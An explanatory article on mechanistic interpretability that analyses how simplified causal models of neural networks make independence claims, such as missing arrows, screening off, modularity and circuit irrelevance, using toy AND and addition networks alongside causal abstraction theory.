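# False independence claims in simplified causal explanations of neural networks

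## Neural networks as causal models, and the simpler models fitted to them

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers often explain a network with a much smaller *high-level model*, which consists of a few named variables and arrows showing which of them affects which. The high-level model may have only five variables while the network has millions of internal values, so it has to leave nearly everything out. Each omission amounts to an *independence claim*, a statement (explicit, or implied by a missing arrow or component) that one thing has no effect on another. An independence claim that the network violates is *spurious*.

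### The forward pass as a set of equations

When a network receives an input it carries out a forward pass. It computes a first layer of values from the input, a second layer from the first, and so on up to the output. The values in between are its activations, and each has its own equation. A tiny network with inputs x, y and z might consist of three equations:

h₁ = x + y
h₂ = z
output = h₁ + h₂

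Real networks have far more equations, with nonlinear functions in them, but the form is the same.

A set of equations like this is already a causal model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a deterministic causal model as a set of *variables*, each with a range of possible values, and a *mechanism* for each variable, which is a function that fixes its value given the values of the others. The mechanisms determine the arrows in the model's graph. There is an arrow from Y to X, making Y a parent of X, if, with all the other variables held at some setting **z**, there are two values y and y′ for which X's mechanism gives different results, F_X(**z**, y) ≠ F_X(**z**, y′). One such case is enough for an arrow, so omitting an arrow is a much stronger claim, that changing Y doesn't change X at any setting of the other variables. The tiny network has no arrow from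 z to h₁ because changing z never changes h₁.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reading to language models. The input serves as the outside conditions, the activations and outputs are the variables, and the graph of the computation is the causal graph. The paper adds that the usual difficulties of causal research are almost reversed here. An epidemiologist has to infer the causal structure from patchy data, whereas someone studying a network knows the structure with certainty, down to the individual parameter, and can measure every variable at once. The difficulty is in interpreting the network, because it has an enormous number of parameters and almost none of them stands for anything obvious.

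An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the notation of causal inference, do(h₁ = 9) means that h₁ takes the value 9 whatever x and y are. In a network, a programmer can do this by pausing the forward pass, overwriting the activation, and letting the later layers run. With the input (1, 2, 3), the tiny network normally outputs 6. Under do(h₁ = 9), it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

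Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and every layer adds something to it. *Attention heads* add information that they fetch from the current and other token positions, while *MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons) add the result of a computation on one position's vector alone. For the models that McGrath and colleagues describe, the equation for layer l is

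zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where z is the residual stream, a the summed output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP layer. Each of these terms is a variable that a researcher can overwrite.

### Adding three numbers

The standard teaching example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and always outputs their sum. It could add the first two numbers first, the last two first, or all three at once, and we can't tell which from its outputs alone. One hypothesis is that it computes S₁ = x + y, holds z in a separate variable w, and then outputs S₁ + w, as a person might. These variables, and the arrows showing which depend on which, form the high-level model.

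Testing the hypothesis requires an *alignment*, a map from each high-level variable to the activations that stand for it. Here it might pair S₁ with the activations at some location L₁ and w with those at L₂. In the general definition of Geiger and colleagues, an alignment assigns each high-level variable a group of network variables and a function that maps the group's state to a value of that high-level variable. The groups do not overlap, and the remaining network variables form one more group that corresponds to nothing in the high-level model. The groups need not consist of whole neurons, since researchers often first rotate the coordinates of the activation space so that a high-level variable can correspond to a direction involving many neurons.

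The test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input, the *base*, but replaces an internal value with the one from a run on another input, the *source*. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, S₁ is 9 on the source, and putting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher records the activations at L₁ during the run on (4, 5, 6), pastes them in at L₁ during the run on (1, 2, 3), and reads the output. If the output is also 12, the network has behaved as the hypothesis predicts.

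One successful swap proves little. If a network adds the *last* two numbers first, and a researcher mistakes the location of that sum for L₁, the swap gives 1 + 5 + 6, which is again 12. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the same example uses the same source but takes (1, 3, 5) as the base. The swap then gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 if the network adds the first two numbers first, and 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 if it adds the last two first. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the network and the high-level model agree, called the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

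In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the example to a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. They then wrote several alternative high-level models, each with a single intermediate variable P. P was one of the inputs in some models, the sum of two inputs in others, and the total in one. For each layer, they searched the residual stream for a set of directions that could serve as P.

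Up to layer 4, the models in which P is a single input fitted well, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the model in which P is the total still fitted. In the layers between, every other model fitted partially. Of the three pairwise sums, X + Y fitted best, which Pîslar and colleagues attribute to GPT-2 having access to X but not Z when it processes Y. The model in which P is the total was perfectly accurate at every layer. They call it the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the sum is computed.

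### Patching, ablation and circuits

Interchange interventions belong to a wider family that goes by the name of *activation patching*: overwrite the activations of some components with reference values, and measure how far the output moves. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the effect of a set of components S on input x is

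M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S overwritten))

where f is the network and M is some score of its output, such as how strongly it favours the right answer. Usage is loose. Some researchers use "activation patching" for interchange interventions only, and others include ablations.

An *ablation* is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. The three common kinds differ in what they put in the component's place. The table shows each applied to the partial sum S₁ when the base is (1, 2, 3) and all inputs lie between 1 and 10.

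| Ablation | Replacement | S₁ becomes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 6 |
| Zero | zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | the average over a reference set (here, all inputs) | 11 | 14 |
| Resampling | the value on another input, here (7, 9, 2) | 16 | 19 |

Zero is an arbitrary choice, even though it looks like the natural one. No two numbers between 1 and 10 add up to 0, so the later part of the network receives a value that it never receives in normal use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is also no reason to expect zero to be the neutral state of real components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of built-in offset.

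Mean ablation keeps that offset. It removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what they have in common, so what it removes depends on which reference inputs are chosen. Resampling substitutes a value that the component actually produces on some input, so the result depends on which input is used. McGrath and colleagues saw large differences between replacements and averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

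Resampling and interchange are the same operation on the network, but they differ in what the researcher predicts. Researchers usually use resampling to measure how much the behaviour degrades. In an interchange intervention, a high-level model predicts the exact new output, so any output other than 19 in the last row of the table is evidence against that model.

Ablation also allows a second way of simplifying a network, which is to keep only a few of its own components. A *circuit* is the part of the network said to carry out a task, and its *complement* is everything else. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to" should be "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, covering 1.1% of all pairs of a head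 and a token position. Running a circuit on its own means running the whole network with the complement ablated.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging activations over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They intervened only on attention heads, so the MLP layers kept running.

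Many explanations include both a circuit, which lists parts of the network, and a high-level model, which describes what those parts compute. For example, Wang and colleagues matched the main groups of attention heads in their circuit to a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

### What the simpler model is for, and how it gets simple

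Anyone with a network's weights can explain an output completely, without a simpler model, by going through the arithmetic. But as the Stanford AI Lab post points out, such an explanation does not answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the network is robust to a certain kind of input, treats groups of people fairly, or is safe to deploy. Wang and colleagues hope that knowing the mechanism will help to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and to find and fix errors. Barez and colleagues also cite safety assurance, because behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and they give no guarantee beyond the inputs tested.

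All of these uses depend on the explanation's omissions being correct. An engineer who repairs the part that computes S₁ assumes that w will not change. An auditor who approves the network after inspecting a circuit assumes that the circuit's complement does not matter.

Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment can be broken down into three operations. *Marginalisation* drops variables and links their parents directly to their children. *Variable merge* combines several variables into one. *Value merge* treats different values of a variable as the same.

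Their example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons. The first holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, the second does the same for x₂ − x₁, and the third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half their sum. For (5, 3), the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. To simplify the network, they drop the third neuron, merge the first two, and then reduce the merged variable to a yes or no for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting high-level model outputs x₁ if the value is yes and x₂ if it is no, which gives the right answer for every input.

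The simplified model leaves out the size of the gap between the two numbers. Geiger and colleagues present each step as a valid abstraction of the one before, but the last step fails an interchange intervention. Suppose the base is (5, 3), the source is (1, 9), and the merged variable's value in the base is replaced with its value in the source. That value is "no", so the high-level model outputs the second number of the base, 3. In the network, the first two neurons now hold 0 and 8, the third still holds 8, and the output is 8. The network uses the size of the gap as well as its direction, so the claim that the size makes no difference is false. No test on ordinary inputs could have revealed this, because the two models agree on all of them.

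## What a simplified model says does not matter

The false claim about the larger of two numbers concerned an omitted detail inside one variable, the size of a gap. High-level models also omit arrows between variables and whole parts of the network. Each kind of omission can lead to false claims in its own way, and a network with two inputs is enough to show most of them.

Let a and b be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. AND gives 1 if both arguments are 1, and 0 otherwise.

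| | First variable | Second variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model | V₁ = a | V₂ = b | Y = V₁ AND V₂ |
| Network | N₁ = a | N₂ = b AND N₁ | Y = N₁ AND N₂ |

The alignment pairs V₁ with N₁ and V₂ with N₂. On the four possible inputs the two systems behave as follows.

| a, b | V₂ | N₂ | Output of high-level model | Output of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
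| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The high-level model and the network always give the same output, but their internal values differ on one input, (0, 1), where V₂ is 1 and N₂ is 0. In the high-level model, V₂ copies b regardless of a, whereas N₂ in the network copies b only when a is 1.

### Missing arrows

A missing arrow from A to B is the claim that A has no direct effect on B. If Z stands for all the other variables in the high-level model, the claim is that

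B under do(A = x, Z = z) = B under do(A = x′, Z = z), for all x, x′ and z.

This negates Geiger and colleagues' test for an arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is relative to the chosen variables, since an effect that looks direct may run through a variable that the model leaves out. So if a network passes information from A's activations to B's through an activation that the high-level model omits, the missing arrow is false, even if no single weight connects the two.

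The high-level model above has no arrow from V₁ to V₂, which implies that V₁ has no direct effect on V₂. This is false in the network, because when b is held at 1, changing N₁ from 0 to 1 also changes N₂ from 0 to 1. When b is held at 0, N₂ stays at 0 whatever N₁ is, so a researcher who tried only inputs with b = 0 would miss the error. The claims implied by the other missing arrows are all true. N₁ does not depend on b, and the inputs affect the output only through N₁ and N₂.

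One counterexample refutes a missing arrow, but failing to find one in a few attempts is weak evidence that the arrow should be missing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes how tests that change one thing and watch for a change in the outcome tend to miss causes when several of them are each sufficient. For example, suppose Y is 1 if either A or B is 1, and both are 1. Changing either one alone leaves Y at 1, so each looks irrelevant.

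### Screening off

A variable screens off its causes if, once a researcher fixes its value, they make no further difference downstream. For a high-level variable V, this means that only V's value matters to later computation, and not the exact state of the activations that stand for it. Write N for those activations, π for the function that translates their state into a value of V, and R for the activations that stand for the other variables. The claim is that

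Y under do(N = n, R = r) = Y under do(N = n′, R = r), whenever π(n) = π(n′).

The network that finds the larger of two numbers violates this, because the size of the gap changes its output even when the merged variable stays at "no".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a statistical version of the same failure. Suppose a quantity Z influences both X and Y, which don't influence each other. Once Z is known exactly, X doesn't help predict Y. If Z is replaced with a coarser variable that records only whether Z is high or low, X still carries information about where in the "high" range Z lies, so X and Y remain correlated even when the coarser variable is known. Alignments for real networks routinely coarsen variables in this way, because they translate a vector of real numbers into one of a few named values.

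The AND network passes trivially. N₂ has only two states, and the alignment keeps them apart.

### Modularity

High-level models usually imply that a researcher can change one variable while the others go on working as before. If the model contains no path of arrows from A to B, the claim is that

π_B(N_B) under do(N_A = n) = π_B(N_B) without the intervention, for every input and every n,

where N_A and N_B are the activations that stand for A and B, and π_B translates the state of N_B into a value of B.

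If a researcher runs the AND network on (1, 1) and sets N₁ to 0, N₂ falls from 1 to 0, whereas V₂ in the high-level model would stay at 1. The independence claim is therefore false. But both systems output 0, and an interchange intervention on V₁ that compares only outputs never reveals the error, so the researcher has to check N₂ itself.

Modularity fails in this network because the high-level model omits an arrow, but it can also fail without an omitted arrow. For example, if a researcher reads A off one activation, h₁, and B off the sum h₁ + h₂, then raising h₁ by 1 to change A also raises B by 1, even though the network doesn't compute B from A. Geiger and colleagues exclude this case by defining an alignment so that the groups of activations can't overlap. Finding one direction for A and another for B in separate searches doesn't exclude it.

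### Irrelevance of the complement

A circuit comes with the claim that the rest of the network makes no difference to the task:

f(x) = f(x with the complement set to c), for every input x and every replacement c in an agreed set.

The agreed set of replacements is part of the claim. Hardly anyone would make the claim for all possible replacements, since large enough values in the complement would disrupt almost any network. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their circuit only against mean ablation.

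A circuit can leave out connections as well as components. In the AND network, every component has a counterpart in the high-level model, but the connection from N₁ to N₂ does not, so it belongs to the complement. Whether this connection counts as irrelevant depends entirely on what replaces the value it carries. If the replacement is a constant 1, N₂ becomes a copy of b, so the network turns into the high-level model and every output is right. If it is a constant 0, the output is 0 even on (1, 1). If it is the value of a from another random input, the output is wrong one time in eight, when a and b are both 1 and the other input has a = 0.

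### Correlation and intervention

All four formulas concern what happens when a researcher sets a value, whereas statistical independence over a dataset concerns only values that arise on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the difference with two effects of a common cause, such as a barometer reading X and a storm Y that both depend on air pressure. The reading helps predict the storm, so Pr(Y | X = x) ≠ Pr(Y). Changing the reading by hand does not affect the storm, so Pr(Y | do(X = x)) = Pr(Y).

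Two variables can be correlated in a dataset even when there is no causal arrow between them. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) takes two independent coin flips and keeps only the cases in which they agree. In those cases, each coin determines the other. Similarly, if a dataset for the AND network contained only (0, 0) and (1, 1), V₁ and V₂ would be perfectly correlated although neither affects the other. N₂ would also equal b on every input in the dataset, so even a complete record of the activations would match the high-level model's predictions.

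Two variables can also be uncorrelated in a dataset even though one affects the other. Suppose we change the network so that N₂ is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match, and the output is 1 only if N₁ is 1 and N₂ is 0. The output is still a AND b. Changing a alone always changes N₂. But if a and b are independent fair coin flips, N₂ is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so a and N₂ are uncorrelated.

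### The Markov condition and graph faithfulness

Two conditions connect a causal graph to data. Under the *Markov condition*, a variable's parents screen it off from everything except its own descendants:

Pr(X | parents of X, W) = Pr(X | parents of X), for any W that contains no descendants of X.

In the high-level model for the AND network, V₂ has b as its only parent, so a should carry no further information about V₂ once b is known. In the network, a determines N₂ whenever b is 1. If the inputs are fair coin flips, a therefore provides half a bit of information about N₂ on average, given b, and one could detect the missing arrow by recording N₂, without intervening.

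*Graph faithfulness* is the converse of the Markov condition. It holds when the data contain no independences beyond those that the Markov condition implies. This differs from circuit faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. A researcher who sees no correlation between two activations and concludes that neither affects the other is assuming graph faithfulness. The network with the matching test violates it, because a affects N₂ even though the two are uncorrelated.

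That violation is a coincidence. If b were 1 on 90% of inputs, N₂ would be 1 on 90% of inputs with a = 0 and on 10% of those with a = 1, so the dependence would be obvious. The standard textbook violation, in which one variable influences another along two paths whose effects exactly cancel, is also a coincidence. For linear models, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that the parameter settings that produce such cancellation have measure zero, so a random draw would essentially never produce them. It therefore treats graph faithfulness as a methodological reason to prefer one graph over another, not as a truth about causation.

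Deterministic relations break graph faithfulness without any coincidence. In the example that Garrabrant and colleagues use, X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus some noise. X is independent of Z given Y, and Y is also independent of Z given X, because the list fixes the mean. The natural graph, X → Y → Z, implies only the first of these independences. No graph can imply both without also implying something false, because if Y separates X from Z in a graph, and X separates Y from Z, then Z has no connection to either, whereas here Z depends on both.

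This is normal in interpretability, where every activation is a function of the input and every high-level variable is a function of activations. For example, a and b together fix both N₂ and the output of the AND network, so once we know a and b, learning one adds no information about the other. This independence doesn't justify deleting the arrow from N₂ to the output, because setting N₂ to 0 on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0.

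Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a list of independent background factors. Each variable has a *history*, the set of factors it depends on, and two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories share no factor. V₁ and V₂ have the histories {a} and {b}, so they are structurally independent. N₁ and N₂ have the histories {a} and {a, b}, so they are not, even with the matching version of N₂. The paper proves that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every distribution that keeps the factors independent, so variables that are independent only for a particular choice of coin do not qualify. It mentions neural network interpretability as a possible application but does not develop one.

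### Two inputs that always agree

A small example shows how much the set of permitted inputs matters. A network has inputs X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, X₄ copies X₂, and the output X₅ copies X₃, so X₂ has no influence on the output. Now suppose the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed high-level model is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. The alignment pairs Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅, as expected, but it pairs Y₁ with X₂, the wrong input. The explanation still passes because the chain matches the network under every intervention on the middle variable. For example, when the input is (0, 0) and X₃ is set to 1, X₂, X₃ and X₅ have the values 0, 1 and 1, and so do Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ under the matching intervention. But on the input (1, 0) without an intervention, the chain predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

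The explanation has no arrow from X₁ to X₃, which implies that X₁ doesn't affect X₃. Testing this claim takes two runs that differ in X₁ and agree in X₂, but the permitted inputs include no such pair. On those inputs the claim is only vacuously true, as is the claim that X₂ doesn't affect X₃. If researchers can change X₁ while holding X₂ fixed, changing X₁ from 0 to 1 changes X₃, so the claim is false. The definition therefore gives the right verdict as long as it covers combinations of inputs that the dataset lacks.

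One could object that the explanation is good for the inputs it was meant for. No abstraction guarantees anything about other inputs, since for any high-level model and any finite set of inputs, someone can construct a network that fits the model on all of them but not on one more. A milder proposal is to attach the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. The explanation's predictions are then correct, but it still gets the mechanism wrong. Even on (1, 1), the output gets its value from X₁, so an engineer who cut the path from X₂ would not change the behaviour.

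### Whether causal systems are modular

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether modularity is part of causation itself. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that it is. They hold that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects must also accept the causal Markov condition. Modularity is the premise that connects the two. On the usual reading, each equation in a causal model represents a separate mechanism, which can be disrupted without disrupting the rest. If every attempt to change a cause also disturbed its effect by some other route, we could learn nothing about the cause from the change in the effect.

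In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) uses a toaster as a counterexample to the claim that modularity is a universal feature of causation. When the bread is done, a lever moves, which pushes the rack open and also breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact. Cartwright still thinks the lever's movement obviously causes the rack's. Another example is a bomb that nobody can defuse. If modularity were universal, either nobody could build such a bomb or what happened inside it would not be causation.

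Hausman's defence is that a complete cause includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects of one lever won't share all of these. The bolts might be a helping factor for the rack alone. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the device this toaster, not a cause at work inside it. Disturbances don't help either, because they tend to break the link between cause and effect, while modularity requires something that adjusts the effect across its whole range.

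Cartwright also denies that we need modularity to learn about causes or use them. If a manipulation affects the outcome by a side route, and we know how large that effect is, we can subtract it. Medical trials do something similar. Giving people a drug also makes them feel cared for, so researchers give the control group a placebo rather than look for a way to deliver the drug without any psychological effect.

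In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward concede that these criticisms exposed gaps, and they reconstruct their central argument. A companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), adds that violations of the Markov condition would also conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. One objection is that their view confuses causation with one way of testing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the account requires only a fact about what would happen if someone carried out the intervention, not that anyone be able to do so.

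The reconstruction did not end the dispute. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) finds the argument invalid and its conclusion weaker than the Markov condition. A reformulated modularity principle repairs the logic, but according to the paper, the repaired argument probably offers little new insight. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that the proof actually assumes that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, rather than that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

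In a neural network, a programmer can overwrite any activation without changing the other equations, so nothing at that level resembles the bolts. But a researcher proposes the variables of the high-level model, and the network may tie them together as firmly as the lever and the rack. The AND network does this whenever b is 1. Cartwright's point about known side effects also suggests fixing this by adding the arrow from V₁ to V₂, which makes the model slightly less simple.

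### Claiming a dependence that is not there

A high-level model can also make the opposite error and include an arrow that the network lacks. If we change the last equation of the AND network to Y = N₂, the outputs remain correct because N₂ already equals a AND b. But N₁ no longer affects the output when N₂ is held fixed, so the high-level model's arrow from V₁ to Y is false. An intervention that sets the second variable to 1 on input (0, 0) reveals the error, because the network then outputs 1 and the high-level model outputs 0.

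The arrow from N₁ to the output is real in the original network, but N₁ directly affects the output only when N₂ is 1. Seeing this effect requires the combination N₁ = 0, N₂ = 1, which no input produces.

Observational data are often not enough to distinguish the two errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two systems of equations that both contain Y = aX + U. The first adds Z = bX + cY + V. The second adds Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V, which comes from substituting the equation for Y into the first system's equation for Z. Here a, b, c and d are constants, and U, V and W are error terms. The two systems imply exactly the same correlations among X, Y and Z, but intervening on Y changes Z only in the first. The second system therefore makes a false independence claim if the first describes the real mechanism, and the first includes a dependence that doesn't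 exist if the second does.

The two errors have different practical consequences. An engineer misled by an extra arrow prepares for a side effect that does not occur, while one misled by a missing arrow changes V₁ without thinking to check V₂.

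## Exact and approximate abstraction

Researchers can check a high-level model's independence claims one at a time, but a single requirement from the theory of causal abstraction covers most of them at once. The theory defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

### Intervening and translating in either order

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the standard under the name *exact transformation*. It uses two maps, which Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call the state map and the intervention map. The state map, τ, translates a complete state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The intervention map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Every high-level intervention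 under consideration must be the translation of at least one network intervention. The intervention map must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention fixes everything that another fixes, its translation must fix everything that the other's translation fixes.

The requirement is that intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. For every intervention i in an agreed set,

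τ(state of the network under i) = state of the high-level model under ω(i).

The high-level model for the AND network fails this requirement. On the input (1, 1) under do(N₁ = 0), the two routes give the same output but different values of V₂, which is the modularity failure described earlier.

The original definition compares probability distributions rather than single inputs. According to Saulus and colleagues, Beckers and Halpern pointed out in 2019 that an unfortunate choice of distributions can hide a mismatch between mechanisms. This can happen with the earlier variant of the AND network, in which N₂ is 1 when a and b differ. Suppose the high-level model has V₁ = a, V₂ = b, and the variant's output rule, so it outputs 1 only if V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0. If a and b are fair coin flips, N₁ and N₂ behave like two independent coin flips, and so do V₁ and V₂. N₂ is still 1 half the time whichever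 value we give N₁. The distributions therefore match under every intervention on these variables, and the high-level model is an exact transformation of the network. But the high-level model has no arrow from V₁ to V₂, whereas in the network every change to N₁ flips N₂. The outputs also differ on the input (1, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the high-level model outputs 0.

Beckers and Halpern's remedy is the *uniform transformation*, which requires that for every distribution of the network's inputs, some distribution of the high-level model's inputs makes the two models match. As before, the coincidence disappears if b is 1 on 90% of inputs, because the distribution of N₂ then depends on N₁. In the high-level model, V₂ can't depend on V₁, so no distribution of that model's inputs produces a match. Another remedy is to compare the two models on each input separately, and Geiger and colleagues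 leave probability out of their definition.

### Constructive abstraction

The definition of an exact transformation puts few limits on the two maps. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) notes that the definition requires researchers to find the intervention map separately from the state map. A *constructive abstraction* removes most of this freedom by giving each high-level variable its own group of network variables, as in the alignments described earlier. The state map then splits into one small map per high-level variable, and setting a high-level variable V to v corresponds to putting V's group into a state that translates to v.

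*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes the construction as two kinds of clustering. In its example, a nutrition study records the restaurant, the dish, its carbohydrates C, fat F and protein P, and the customer's body mass index. Variable clustering combines C, F and P into one variable, calories. Value clustering treats all combinations with the same total 4C + 9F + 4P as one value. The restaurant belongs to no cluster and drops out. The clusters must have a consistent causal order, so no outside variable may lie downstream of one member of a cluster and upstream of another.

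Suppose a constructive abstraction is exact on every input and for every setting of the groups. Most of the independence claims from the previous section then follow:

- **Missing arrows.** The translated value of B in the network always equals B in the high-level model. If the latter doesn't respond to A, neither does the former.
- **Modularity.** The same reasoning applies when no path of arrows leads from A to B.
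- **Screening off.** Two states of a group that translate to the same value correspond to the same high-level intervention, so they must have the same translated effects.

Even when these guarantees hold, A may change the activations behind B in ways that the state map discards. The guarantees also cover only the interventions in the agreed set.

An exact abstraction does not show that the components outside a circuit are irrelevant. Suppose N₁ copies the input, an activation M copies N₁, and the output copies M. A high-level model in which Y copies V₁ is exact if V₁ represents N₁, Y represents the output, and M is not assigned to any variable. Yet setting M to 0 stops the output from copying the input. Exactness doesn't rule this out because an intervention on M has no counterpart in the high-level model. The claim that components outside a circuit are irrelevant therefore needs a separate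 test.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stronger, *mechanism-level* version of constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction requires interventions to have matching results in the two models. The mechanism-level version also requires each high-level mechanism to correspond to a definite arrangement of the network's mechanisms. They leave open how often typical examples meet this stronger standard.

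A high-level model can match all the observed data and still mispredict the effects of interventions. Xia and Bareinboim describe a drug that patients take in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only wealthy patients. A model with just two variables, treatment and recovery, can match the observed data exactly, including the 85% recovery rate among people who took both doses. But it also predicts 85% recovery if everyone has to take both, when the true figure is 50%. By omitting wealth, the model implicitly assumes that treatment and recovery have no common cause, and observed data on those two variables alone can't refute this assumption.

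### The abstract invariance condition

For some state maps, no exact high-level model exists. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with cholesterol. In their simplified model, LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it, and each is either high (1) or low (0). The risk is 90% if we set LDL to 1 and HDL to 0, and 10% if we set LDL to 0 and HDL to 1. If a high-level model replaces the two variables with total cholesterol, LDL + HDL, the total is 1 in both cases. Whatever risk the model gives for a total of 1 will be wrong for at least one of them.

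The *abstract invariance condition* excludes such cases. It requires low-level states with the same high-level value to have the same high-level effects:

if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then v₁ and v₂ produce the same translated value of every high-level variable,

whatever the outside conditions. The difference LDL − HDL satisfies it in this example, because the only cases it merges, both high and both low, carry the same risk. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model matching all observations, interventions and counterfactuals exists exactly when the condition holds, either for the low-level model itself or for another that is indistinguishable from it in those respects.

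When the condition fails, screening off fails too. Suppose v₁ and v₂ have the same translation but different effects. We can turn v₁ into v₂ by changing one group of activations at a time, and the translation stays the same throughout. The effects must change at some step. At that step, the effects depend on the exact state behind a high-level variable whose value has not changed, which screening off rules out. Conversely, if screening off fails, there are two states that violate the condition.

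Merging values that have different effects can also make the simplified graph wrongly omit an arrow between other variables. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which two insurance companies both offer two cheap plans and one expensive plan. One cheap plan pays 90% of claims and the other pays 10%. The company affects payment only through the plan, so the graph is company → plan → payment. Suppose a data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. The graph still implies that once we set the plan to "cheap", the company makes no difference to payment. But the 90% plan makes up 80% of the cheap plans sold by the first company and only 20% of those sold by the second. If we interpret "cheap" as whichever cheap plan the company would have sold, the chance of payment is 74% with the first company and 26% with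 the second.

Xia and Bareinboim repair the graph by adding an arrow from company to payment. In general, when a variable violates the condition, they add an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children. They also mark its children as having a hidden common cause, because the detail the variable omits can affect several of them. They prove that the repaired graph expresses exactly the constraints that hold.

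The repair can add many arrows. In a chain A → B → C → D where B and C both violate the condition, B's violation adds an arrow from A to C. C then has both A and B as parents, so its violation adds arrows from A and B to D. Every variable now has an arrow to every later one, so the graph contains no independence claims. If most of the variables in an explanation are coarse in this way, removing the false independence claims may leave almost none.

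### Average and worst-case error

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, observe that exact abstractions are rare in practice, partly because abstraction works by ignoring small differences. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern introduced *approximate abstraction* to allow for this. In the version that Saulus and colleagues use, a high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error η if

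average of d(τ(network under i on input x), high-level model under ω(i) on input x) ≤ η,

where d is a distance between high-level states, and the average runs over interventions i and inputs x. One can also take the maximum instead of the average. Felekis and colleagues cite earlier work that uses the average over interventions and earlier work that uses the maximum.

The choice between average and maximum error matters a great deal for missing arrows. Suppose we add a flag r to the AND network that is 1 on one input in a thousand. When r is 0, N₂ copies b. When r is 1, N₂ is b AND N₁, as before. The high-level model stays the same, with V₂ = b, and its outputs are still always right. Let d be 1 if any high-level variable has the wrong value and 0 otherwise, and suppose we apply do(N₁ = 0) half the time and do(N₁ = 1) the other half. An error occurs only when r and b are both 1 and the intervention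 sets N₁ to 0, so the average error is 0.001 × ½ × ½ = 0.00025, while the maximum error is 1.

The average error is only 0.00025, but on inputs with r = 1, omitting the arrow is as wrong as it was in the original AND network. If r marks unusual requests that a safety auditor cares about, an auditor who looks only at the average will miss the errors on those requests. The maximum error is 1 both here and in the original AND network, where the average error is a thousand times larger, so the maximum can't distinguish an arrow that often matters from one that almost never does.

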